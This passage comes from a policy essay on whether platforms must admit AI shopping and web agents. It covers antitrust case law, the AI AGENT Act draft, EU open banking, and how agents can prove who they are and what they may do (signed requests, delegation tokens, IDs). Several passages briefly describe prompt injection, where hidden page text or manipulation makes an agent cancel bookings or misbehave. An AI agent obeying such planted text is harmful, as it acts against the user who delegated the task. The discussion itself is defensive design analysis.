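Platforms have a more basic reply, which is that they own their servers and owe nobody access. American competition law largely supports them.

The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors. Curtis Trinko's law firm, a customer of one competitor, claimed that Verizon had deliberately filled rivals' orders badly, and that this violated antitrust law as well as the statute. The court rejected the antitrust claim. It held that companies generally have no duty to help competitors, and it was wary of creating one because firms may invest less if they have to share the results, judges are poor at setting prices and terms of access, and rivals that must negotiate with each other may start to collude.

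The concern about investment is weaker for shopping agents than it was for telephone lines, since a shop still makes the sale when an agent places the order. The concern about judges is stronger, because a court that ordered Amazon to admit Muse would have to decide how many requests a minute are reasonable, what fee is fair and what to do after every software update. This is a good argument against leaving these decisions to antitrust courts, but not against giving them to a regulator. Pattison and colleagues accept that *Trinko* blocks antitrust claims for most agents and want new legislation instead.

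The rule has narrow exceptions. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket that it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it, and later explained in *Trinko* that ending a profitable arrangement suggested a willingness to lose money to hurt a competitor. Amazon never welcomed Comet, so Perplexity could hardly rely on *Aspen Skiing*. A platform would face a greater risk of liability if it had served outside agents for years and cut them off when it launched its own.

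Another exception covers products redesigned to shut out rivals. Pattison and colleagues cite C.R. Bard, which altered its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fit, and Microsoft's efforts in the 1990s to favour its own browser. Under the version of this rule most favourable to companies, a redesign is unlawful only if it makes no economic sense apart from excluding competitors. A shop that rebuilt its checkout just to confuse agents might break even that version of the rule. But it would probably claim some security benefit, which a court would have trouble disproving.

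The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, could also act against platforms that secretly block or slow agents. A service that advertises full access but quietly slows its subscribers' agents may be deceiving those subscribers about what they are paying for. Platforms would then have to disclose their restrictions, but could keep them.

European law is less protective of owners. Google had refused to make an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in that case that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside apps can abuse its position by refusing one, even if the app could survive without the platform. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise, it may take a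 reasonable time to build the connection and charge a fair price for it. For dominant companies, this rule is close to the second test of proportionality.

### eBay and WhatsApp

eBay's ban on "buy-for-me agents", which Rinehart calls the clearest example of hard exclusion, has been in its user agreement since February 2026. The clause makes an exception for tools that eBay has expressly permitted, so it is really a veto, which eBay can lift for partners it likes.

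eBay's ban looks unnecessary because most retailers, as Rinehart notes, have not followed it. Etsy, Walmart and Target even helped Google develop its Universal Commerce Protocol, a common way for agents and shops to communicate. eBay's best reply is that many of its sellers are private individuals. If an agent buys the wrong lamp from Walmart, a warehouse handles the return, but an eBay seller may have to collect the parcel from a post office and list the lamp again. That burden would justify requiring users to confirm each purchase, and perhaps penalising operators whose agents often return goods, but it doesn't justify excluding an agent whose user has looked at the item and confirmed the purchase.

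The dispute over WhatsApp concerns a slightly different kind of software. Companies such as OpenAI offered chatbots that people could message in WhatsApp, using an interface Meta provides for businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude companies whose main product is a general AI assistant, and gave existing services until January 2026 to leave. Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp. Meta said it had built the interface for businesses that serve customers, and that the chatbots were straining its systems.

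In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. In February 2026 the Commission said that Meta had probably broken EU competition rules and that it intended to order Meta to restore rivals' access while the investigation continued. In March Meta offered to readmit the chatbots in Europe for twelve months if their providers paid a fee for each message.

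By then the dispute had become mostly about price. If the chatbots strained Meta's systems, a fee that reflects the strain easily passes the three tests. A fee so high that no rival could afford to answer its users would fail the tests, as the ban did. This dispute also resembles *Aspen* more than Amazon's dispute with Perplexity does, because Meta had given these companies access before it shut them out.

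### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, the most detailed attempt to write such rules into law is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, about three weeks after releasing a discussion draft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act's main parts would give users a right to delegate their access, require platforms to build interfaces for agents, impose duties of loyalty and care on agents, and require registration with the FTC. The numbers and detailed rules below come from the June draft, which Warner's office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

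A consumer service, such as a shop, social network, personal finance service or AI service, meets the draft's threshold if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. Amazon would qualify, but a rail company with 20 million customers would not, and neither would most travel sites. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, nevertheless lists travel booking among the uses to be opened up.

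Each user of a covered platform could designate one or more agents to shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would get no greater access than its user. The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it connects its own agent to the platform, it would have to offer competitors a connection that works equally well. It would also violate the law if it changed the interface or its terms of use with the purpose or substantial effect of unreasonably keeping agents out. The law of the sea has a similar rule against hampering ships in practice.

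The interface under S. 5051 is separate from the platform's ordinary pages. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not cover agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Amazon could therefore presumably keep blocking Comet on its ordinary pages, as long as it offered Perplexity the interface. This separation helps everyone concerned about fraud, since the platform knows that whatever uses the interface is an agent and can revoke its access without locking out the customer. The danger is that the platform, which builds the interface, may do it badly.

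Agent operators would take on duties in return. An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records in real time. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and users could not waive any of these duties.

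One of these duties in the draft forbids agents to keep user data for advertising or any other secondary commercial purpose, which would seem to rule out training a model on a passenger's bookings. But the draft defines user data as information that someone can link to a specific person, so this duty would not stop an operator from copying a newspaper article or a list of fares for its own ends.

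Operators would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interface. The FTC could let them register by vouching for themselves, and either the FTC or an independent certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise. The draft also counts users who run their own agents as operators, so a programmer who sets up free software at home to reorder coffee would apparently have to register first.

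A platform could refuse an agent if its operator had not registered, if the user had withdrawn consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It could also set privacy and security standards "reasonably necessary" to address a threat, and refuse agents that did not meet them. In that case, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC, explain them to the operator and allow 14 days to fix the problem, but it could keep the agent out in the meantime. The draft puts the 14 days in square brackets, which usually means the number is open to change. The operator could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

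Much of this is proportional restriction put into statutory language. A platform could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising is not on that list, though platforms would surely argue that it is a cost. The draft's weakest point is that it sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A startup that Amazon wrongly shut out in October could miss the whole Christmas season before winning its appeal.

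### What the bill leaves open

Davis Wright Tremaine show that S. 5051 does not settle when an agent's purchase binds its user, or who pays when an agent misreads an instruction or is manipulated by prompt injection. They use an example similar to one in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one at three times the expected price. The June draft would only set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. Senators discussed liability more broadly at a hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a separate bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents.

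The draft does not mention the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, either. But it preserves a list of federal privacy laws and "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law", and a platform could argue that this includes the Act. The argument would fail against a registered agent using the interface, which the platform must let in, but it might still work against an agent that uses the ordinary pages.

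Critics mostly doubt that the bill's mechanisms can work yet. Rinehart, writing months before the draft appeared, argued that it was premature to mandate access while the risks were poorly understood, and that policy should leave room for competing protocols. Goodman, who is broadly sympathetic to the bill's aims, doubts that agents' compliance with their duties can be verified, partly because there are no reliable records of why an agent did something. It would also be hard to tell a disloyal agent from one that misjudged what its user wanted. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and would be tempted to control the agency if it decided which companies' agents may enter every large American platform.

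The technical objection is the less serious one. The draft gives standards bodies and the FTC time to work, and legal deadlines often push an industry to build what it had called impossible. The objection about the FTC is harder to answer because registration makes the rest of the bill safe for platforms. Relying more on independent certifiers, with appeals to a court, would help.

The case in favour is mainly about competition. Senator Mark Warner's office argues that guaranteed access would let startups compete with the largest technology companies on equal terms and give users agents that work for them. Public endorsements are scarce. The statements of support his office released with the full package of AI bills praise three of the other bills but do not mention this one.

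The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee the day Warner introduced it. It appears to have made no progress since. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Earlier laws that opened closed systems

Legislators and regulators have forced owners to admit outsiders before. Goodman cites the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the US telecommunications regulator ruled that telephone companies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network. AT&T had argued that outside equipment could damage the network. The regulator let the company guard against actual harm but not ban devices in general. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective connector from it, which the regulator eventually replaced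 with a system of registered equipment. Warner's bill would start with a registry, without an earlier stage like AT&T's connector.

The closest precedent is open banking in the European Union. In the early 2000s, firms such as Germany's Sofort began making payments by logging in to customers' online bank accounts with the customers' codes. Banks objected, and German banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering their codes on such firms' pages. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that these terms unlawfully restricted competition. By then the EU had adopted its 2015 payment services directive, which settled the matter in the firms' favour. Detailed technical rules have applied since September 2019.

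| | EU open banking | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must open up | Every provider of payment accounts that customers can reach online | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
| Who may enter | Firms that a financial regulator has licensed or registered, with insurance or a similar guarantee | Operators registered with the FTC; no insurance required |
| Contract with the owner | The bank may not insist on one | The platform may set fair and reasonable terms |
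| Rate limit | Four account checks a day unless the customer is asking at that moment or the bank agrees to more | The platform sets reasonable thresholds |
| Grounds for refusal | Evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access | No registration, repeated fraud, withdrawn consent, or failure to meet security standards |
| If the interface fails | The firm may use the customer's own login page, unless the regulator has exempted the bank | No provision |
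| If a payment was unauthorised | The bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the firm if it was at fault | Left to a working group |

The last two rows contain the best ideas for agents. A bank that neglects its interface may have to let outside firms use its ordinary pages, so it has a reason to keep the interface working. Warner's bill instead relies on the threat of FTC action, which is slower. A customer whose money goes missing gets it back without first having to establish whose software failed. This matters even more when the software is an AI model that nobody can fully explain.

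Open banking also ran into trouble after it became law. Some banks built slow or unreliable interfaces, or added so many steps that customers gave up. In 2023 the European Commission proposed new rules with a list of forbidden obstacles. Goodman reports similar trouble in enforcing the interoperability duties that the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes on very large platforms such as Apple and Meta.

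Agents would be harder still. A bank account offers a few standard operations, such as showing a balance or sending a payment, and regulators already supervised the banks. Shops, social networks and booking sites have little in common, and an agent may try to do anything a person can do on them. A sensible start would be simple operations where the user's claim is strongest, such as seeing one's own orders, cancelling a subscription or changing a booking, leaving posting and bulk searching for later.

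## What an agent must disclose about itself and how it proves it

Most of the alternatives to a ban require the platform to know something about its visitors. The rail company needs to know which requests come from the same passenger to limit each passenger's agent to one fare check every ten minutes, and it needs to know who runs a faulty agent to complain about it. Amazon's rules already require agents to identify themselves, and Warner's bill would require their operators to register. But identification can mean disclosing at least five different things, and an agent may have good reason to disclose some and keep others private.

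### Five kinds of disclosure

| What the agent discloses | What the rail company can do with it | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| That it is automated | Leave the visit out of its audience figures, or keep agents out of places meant for people | Little by itself, though the site may treat the visit worse |
| Who operates it | Complain to the operator, or limit all of its agents together | Reveals which AI product the user has |
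| Which instance it is | Stop one faulty copy and leave the others alone | Gives sites a number they can use to follow the user around |
| For whom it acts | Apply that person's subscription, limits or ban | Ends anonymity |
| What the user authorised | Refuse a purchase the user never asked for | Reveals the user's plans and budget |

An instance is one running copy of an agent, roughly one conversation with one user.

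How much privacy the passenger loses by being named depends on what information the site already has. The passenger has logged in on the booking page, so naming them there reveals nothing new. On the public timetable, naming them would end the anonymity that readers normally have.

An agent that discloses only that it is software can still reveal something private about its user. If a blind passenger uses software to read and click for them, the software would hint at their disability on every site where it identified itself. Disclosing what the user has authorized can also cost the user money. If the agent tells the rail company that it may pay up to $15 to change trains, the company learns that it could charge that much. Ideally, the company would learn only that the user has approved this particular fare.

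### Names and addresses

The oldest form of disclosure is the name that a browser or bot gives in its user-agent string. Anyone can put "ChatGPT-User" in their own program's string, so the string doesn't prove who sent it. Sites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent that presents itself as Chrome is not always trying to deceive. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chrome's engine may want to do this so that pages work properly.

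An operator can back up its claimed identity by publishing the internet addresses its agents use. This is better evidence than a name alone, because a site sends its reply to the address a request came from, and an impostor elsewhere would not normally receive it. But many operators rent servers from cloud companies, which may assign the same address to another customer the next month. A site with an outdated list then blocks the operator's agent or admits someone else's.

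Identifying bots by IP address hurts small operators most. Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot loses its reputation when it changes address, and that a bot sharing an address may be blamed for what others at that address do. Buying a dedicated block of addresses avoids both problems, but it is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

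### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth replaces an agent's claim about itself with a digital signature. It is a proposed standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the operator signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key on its own website. Anyone can use the public key to check that a request was signed by the holder of the private key, since no one else can make a valid signature.

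Suppose a hosted agent opens the passenger's booking page. Its request might contain the following, with invented names for the two sites.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Fetch a page |
| Site | rail.example |
| Page | Booking 48213 |
| Signature-Agent | operator.example, where the operator publishes its keys |
| Parts the signature covers | The action, the site, the page and the Signature-Agent line |
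| Created | 14:00:00 |
| Expires | 14:01:00 |
| Key | A fingerprint of the public key to use |
| Tag | web-bot-auth |
| Signature | A long string that the operator computed from the parts above with its private key |

The rail company, or a network company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, then makes four checks:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the key directory, a list of public keys at a fixed location on operator.example. On later visits it can use a saved copy.
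2. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature with that key. If someone has changed the page number or the expiry time, the test fails.
4. It confirms that the time is not yet past 14:01.

If the operator's website is down, the rail company can't complete the first check. Meunier and Major want sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, because a site can't tell from an outage whether the agent is genuine.

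The example is stricter than the draft standard, which requires an agent to sign only the name of the site, the Signature-Agent line, and details such as the times and the key. The recommended maximum life of a signature is 24 hours. If an agent signed only the minimum, anyone who captured one request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until it expired. A stranger could then pass as the operator's agent, but could not open the passenger's booking without the login cookie. The signature also leaves out the body of a request unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body. This matters when the agent changes the seat, because the new seat number would usually be in the body.

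A valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at operator.example signed the request. The rail company has to learn from another source that a particular domain belongs to OpenAI or Meta. A fraudster can register a plausible domain, publish a key there and sign every request validly, then move to a new domain when sites start blocking the old one. Even a genuine operator's signature does not show that its agent will behave well. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same point about the whole effort to give agents identities, which will help a site identify who is requesting access but not decide whether to grant it.

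According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned at a November 2025 working-group meeting that anyone can host someone else's public key on their own site. Meunier and Major's draft addresses a related trick. A fraudster first sends a request signed with their own key and giving their own address, so that the rail company saves the key. The next request uses the same key but gives OpenAI's address. If the company looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it recognizes the key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address that published it.

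An operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but a site that has saved a copy of the directory keeps accepting the key until that copy expires. In the draft's sample directory, this takes a day.

Signing suits agents that run on the operator's servers, where the operator can guard the private key. It is harder for an agent that runs in the user's own browser. If every copy of Comet contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it. Giving each copy its own key would identify the person at the computer, and Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request before the browser sends it. This would slow the agent slightly and show Perplexity every page the agent requests, but Perplexity already receives much of that information to choose the agent's clicks.

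### Delegation tokens

The rail company can't learn anything about the passenger from the operator's signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of tokens that would let a site verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted it to take a particular action.

They build on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, in which an identity provider vouches for a user to other sites. In the rail example it would work like this:

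1. The passenger logs in with the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement about who the passenger is.
2. The passenger registers the agent with the provider, perhaps automatically when first setting it up. An agent-ID token then describes the agent, and can include its capabilities and known limitations.
3. The passenger signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It might allow the agent to move booking 48213 to any train this afternoon, spend up to $15 and work until six o'clock.
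4. The rail company checks all three tokens before it changes the seat.

Today an agent often presents the user's own cookie or token. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this impersonation and describes an alternative, the on-behalf-of token, which names the user and the agent separately. If an agent wrongly cancels the colleague's seat, the rail company can see from an on-behalf-of token that an agent did it, whereas a borrowed cookie makes it look as if the passenger did.

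Agents also hand work to other agents. A travel agent might ask a payment agent to pay the fare difference, and the rail company then needs to trace the permission back through both. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require each agent in the chain to pass on no more permission than it received. The payment agent could spend the $15 but not access the rest of the passenger's account.

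The passenger also needs a way to state these limits precisely. South and colleagues distinguish tasks, such as rebooking a train, from resources, such as one booking or one payment card. Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources because it can list them. People find it easier to describe tasks in plain language, but a model can misread the description, and hidden text on a page can make it do something else. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules about resources, which the user then reviews. If someone tricked the agent into trying to cancel all the passenger's trips, the attempt would fail because the rules cover only booking 48213.

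A delegation token proves that the user granted a permission, but not that the agent is still doing what the user wants. A hijacked agent still holds a valid token, so the token protects mainly by limiting what the hijacker can do. The token also may not identify a real person, since the provider might know only an email address.

If sites check tokens with the identity provider, the provider can also learn and record which sites the agent has visited. As a remedy, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the agent carries and that let it disclose only the facts a site needs. They take more work to deploy than OpenID Connect, which already has well-tested software.

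### A number for each instance

Suppose hidden text on a web page confuses one user's agent, and the agent starts sending thousands of malformed requests to the rail site. The operator's signature covers all its users, so the site can either block every agent from that operator or put up with this one. If the agent has its own access token, the site can revoke that token, but the agent can still cause trouble elsewhere.

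*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID. The ID would contain an identifier, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the conversation, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the instance. The paper suggests including a document describing the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created. In the rail example, several sites could report the same identifier to the operator, which could then shut down that one instance and tell its user.

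The links between agents also help in investigating deliberate misuse. In another of their examples, a user's agent starts several others, run by different companies, and tells each to make scam phone calls. The police could follow the links from any caller to the original agent and ask its operator who the user was.

An ID is only useful if sites can trust it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the site, invent one and attribute it to a respectable operator, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures can deal with these attacks, but they don't ensure that the information in the ID is correct. OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described its safety testing, so an ID that linked to that document would have led sites to outdated information. Users can also shed a bad record by copying the conversation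 into a new chat, which has a new ID.

Instance IDs threaten privacy even without anyone's name attached. If an agent showed the same ID to a shop, a forum and a clinic, the three could combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. The operator would also have a database linking each ID to an account, and hackers could steal it or governments could demand it.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem from the site's side, where the server sees the intermediary but not the user behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a Hashed User ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. If operators computed a different code for each site, the rail company could block an abusive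 account, but it and a hotel could not use their codes to identify a shared user. A single code for the whole web would bring back the tracking problem.

### What the standards bodies have done

The IETF has finished its general standard for signing web requests, but not Web Bot Auth, which applies that method to bots and agents. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists April 2026 as the working group's target for sending its main specifications for final review. The group adopted the current draft only on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

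The group's charter is also narrow. It covers agents that visit ordinary websites for users, but excludes authenticating those users, tracking the reputation of bots and finding bots that do not take part. Work on delegation is at an earlier stage. Hardt and Meunier (2026), in *HTTP Signature-Key Header*, propose a way to send keys with a signed request, including pseudonymous keys and keys that come with a delegation token. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a session on delegation and traceability at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, and observes that the internet's standards community has worked on most of these problems for decades. Rijo reports that a new coalition plans to bring agent identity to the IETF, but the coalition's members remain unnamed.

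The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations run in their own systems, where one organisation controls both the agent and most of what it interacts with. A shopping agent is a harder case because it acts on a website that someone else controls.

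The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 had stable user-agent strings and published IP address ranges. Nearly as many looked like human users because they had Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI.

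Adoption has since grown a little. Search Engine Journal reported that Google was experimenting with Web Bot Auth for Google-Agent. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon started blocking the agent. Meta did not announce the change, and few of Muse's requests were signed at the end of that month. A site that refused every unsigned request would therefore block most of Muse's traffic and nearly all of the site's human visitors.

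### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves and the users who authorised them. They argue that delegation cannot work otherwise, because nobody can expect a platform to honour a permission it cannot check.

Identification would also protect bystanders from overly broad blocking. Nottingham writes that sites usually deal with a troublesome bot by blocking its internet address, which can shut out everyone else who uses that address, often long after the bot has gone. The people affected don't learn why they were blocked or what to do about it. If the site could identify the agent, it could act against that agent alone and explain the problem to its operator.

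However, thieves with stolen passwords will not obey a duty to identify themselves. The duty would help sites find abusers only once so many honest agents signed their requests that an unsigned one looked suspicious. The web is far from that point, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most requests have none. Sites can also deal with overload without identifying anyone because, as Nottingham notes, they can slow down whoever sends too many requests.

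The duty would also make it easier for platforms to block rivals. Before Muse began to sign, Amazon had to recognise it by other means. A reliable signature lets Amazon, or any shop with its own assistant, exclude Meta's agents with a single rule and no risk of blocking customers by mistake. Some sites might let the agent in but show it different prices. Nottingham reports anecdotal evidence that sites more often withhold content from bots they distrust than offer extra content to bots they trust. A consumer group that wanted to know what ordinary shoppers pay would have good reason to send an agent that did not identify itself.

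Pattison and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing duties for platforms as well as agents. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why, and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. Amazon could then recognise Muse but would need a good reason to refuse it. However, the duties may not arrive together, because a platform can add a duty to identify to its terms at any time, while a duty not to discriminate requires legislation.

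Another worry is that a few companies would decide which agents may use the web. Nottingham records the concern that if sites expect every bot to authenticate, new bots will have more trouble getting started and the market will become more concentrated. Web Bot Auth itself requires no registration or fee, and anyone with a domain can publish a key. But a small shop will not study thousands of unfamiliar domains, and will probably accept whatever list its network company provides. For many sites that company is Cloudflare, which employs one of the draft's two authors. Google employs the other and runs its own crawlers and agents. Nottingham also points out, though, that some bots have more power than the sites they visit, so stronger controls for sites would not always favour the stronger party.

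The most serious objection to disclosure is the loss of anonymous reading. People can look up a disease, a divorce lawyer or a political group on a public website without giving their name, but they would lose that freedom when using an agent that had to say whom it acted for. A duty to name only the operator would affect most users much less, because someone who reads through ChatGPT is hidden among many millions of others. It would still be hard on people who run their own agents, since a programmer who signs requests from a personal domain would in effect be identified to every site the agent visits. The duty would therefore push people who care about privacy towards the largest operators.

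How much an agent must disclose should therefore depend on what it is doing. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend asking for IDs where agents can have a large effect on the world, such as when they make large payments or contact people, while still letting agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a slower rate. An agent that reads a rail company's public timetable should not have to disclose anything about its user. Before the agent buys a ticket, the company can reasonably ask who operates it and what the passenger has allowed it to do. An agent that writes to a stranger should say that it is automated, because strangers are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person.

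The draft standard suits this approach because it lets a site answer an unsigned request with a demand for a signature. The site can therefore leave its public pages open to unsigned requests and ask for a signature only at the checkout. The agent's basic duty would then be to answer truthfully when asked, or leave. Amazon wants more than this, but the duty would rule out an update designed to evade the question.

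*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) similarly advises public services and businesses to check who sent an agent and what that person allowed it to do. It also advises them to set their own limits on consequential actions, with spending caps, fresh confirmations, receipts and ways to undo a mistake. These limits work even when a service cannot tell whether a person or an agent is clicking, so they are more dependable than any duty on agents to identify themselves.

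### Permission without a name

Pattison and colleagues accept that their principles conflict when a user could read a page anonymously. In that case, they suggest that the agent should identify itself as authorised but, by default, not name the person who authorised it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes how an agent could do something close to this, though the design also conceals the operator. An organisation called an anchor first vets the agent or its operator. It might check that the operator is a registered company, or just charge $100. If satisfied, it issues a signed endorsement.

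The agent then visits the rail site and proves that it holds a valid endorsement from this anchor and has not already used it there in the current period, say today. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The rail company gives the agent a credential for a fixed number of requests, perhaps 200. The credential lets the company enforce the limit without revealing which agent is visiting or whether it is the same one that looked at fares this morning. Internet addresses and other traces might still identify the agent.

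This also protects agents from selective blocking. If Meta's and Perplexity's agents hold endorsements from the same anchor, Amazon cannot use the credentials to admit one and refuse the other. Amazon can still refuse every agent that anchor endorses, so the protection fails if each large operator becomes its own anchor.

When agents are anonymous, a site cannot ban one that behaves badly or audit what it did. Password guessing and similar abuse also become harder to detect. If endorsements are easy to get, one operator can collect hundreds and multiply its allowance. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge these limits and warn that their draft has not yet had much security analysis.

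Anonymous credentials still depend on gatekeepers, because somebody has to run the anchors. There must be few anchors, or at least few sets of rules, or agents would have to apply for a new endorsement at every site. But the fewer anchors there are, the more harm each can do by turning an operator away. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large network company could act as an anchor for the sites it serves, which would give a company like Cloudflare another way to shut an operator out. Published criteria and a right of appeal would matter more here than the cryptography.

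Anonymous credentials work well for fares and news articles, where the site mainly needs to limit the load, but not for the booking page, where the rail company already knows the passenger and needs a record of who did what. The IETF working group seems to take both signed requests and anonymous authentication seriously. Its July 2026 agenda gave each of them 40 minutes (IETF, 2026).

### Public registers

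A signature leads to a web address, but someone still has to connect that address to a company that will answer for the agent. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes that operators publish this connection themselves, in a machine-readable card that states who the operator is, what its agent is for, how many requests to expect and which keys it uses. Anyone could compile a list of these cards, and a site could choose which lists to trust. However, operators write their own cards, so the information is only as reliable as the operator who provides it.

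Blycha and colleagues propose a register with legal force that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. Organisations would admit only registered agents. Each entry in the register would come with machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against them as it worked. Revoking the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch".

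This would help the rail company considerably if the agent cancelled the wrong seat, because the company would know whom to pursue. It is much less certain that it could work for consumer agents. Blycha and colleagues list the register's governance, its basis in legislation and evidence from real use as open questions. They also acknowledge agents outside the system as a limit, and those are the agents a platform most needs to trace.

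A register of agents that published the names of their users would repeat, on a larger scale, the privacy mistake made with registers of internet domain names. For many years anyone could look up the name, address and telephone number of the person who had registered a domain, which helped investigators but also spammers and stalkers. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, registrars hid most of these details for individuals, and investigators have complained about it ever since.

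Registering operators makes more sense than registering instances. There are few enough operators for a public body to check that each one exists, has an address for complaints and controls the keys it claims. Instances are created and shut down by the million, so the operator can keep the private record that links each one to a user, to be opened by court order. People who run an agent at home for personal use should be exempt, or at least able to register automatically, free of charge and under a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates to websites, as a model for giving these people IDs. Without something similar, the register would mostly protect companies that can already afford a compliance department.

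## Following a site's rules while inside

Once the rail company knows who operates an agent and has decided to let it in, the agent should follow the company's rules while it carries out its user's task. It first has to find those rules, which most sites put in robots.txt and the terms of service.

A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often disagree. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) collected both documents from 1,895 of the world's most visited websites. On 1,024 of them, the terms prohibited automated copying but robots.txt did not. An agent that checked only robots.txt before copying a page would break the terms of more than half of these sites.

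### Why robots.txt fits agents badly

Robots.txt dates from 1994 and sets rules for which pages a program may fetch. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that agents also click buttons, submit forms and complete whole tasks. A rail company might be glad for agents to look up seats but want a person to approve each payment. With robots.txt, the company can only allow or block access to the pages where these things happen. Many sites add a line asking bots to wait between requests, but this line is not part of the official standard and some crawlers ignore it.

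*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a file that would set out consent and payment terms, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people now expect to serve as a licensing system. A site can instead build a programming interface and issue access tokens, but a small shop or hobby forum rarely has the staff to run one. Many owners therefore block everything that looks automated, including agents that would have followed a reasonable rule if it had reached them.

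### The permission manifest

Marro and colleagues propose a machine-readable file called agent-permissions.json, which states what agents may do on a site's pages. The agent first checks the page it is visiting for a link to the file. If there is no link, it looks for the file at a fixed location on the site. The link lets an owner set special rules for a single page.

| Field | What the owner puts in it |
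|---|---|
| metadata | The version of the format and the date of the last update |
| strict | Whether agents may do things that no rule mentions |
| resource_rules | What agents may do with particular parts of a page, such as a button or a form |
| action_guidelines | Rules in ordinary language about broader behaviour |
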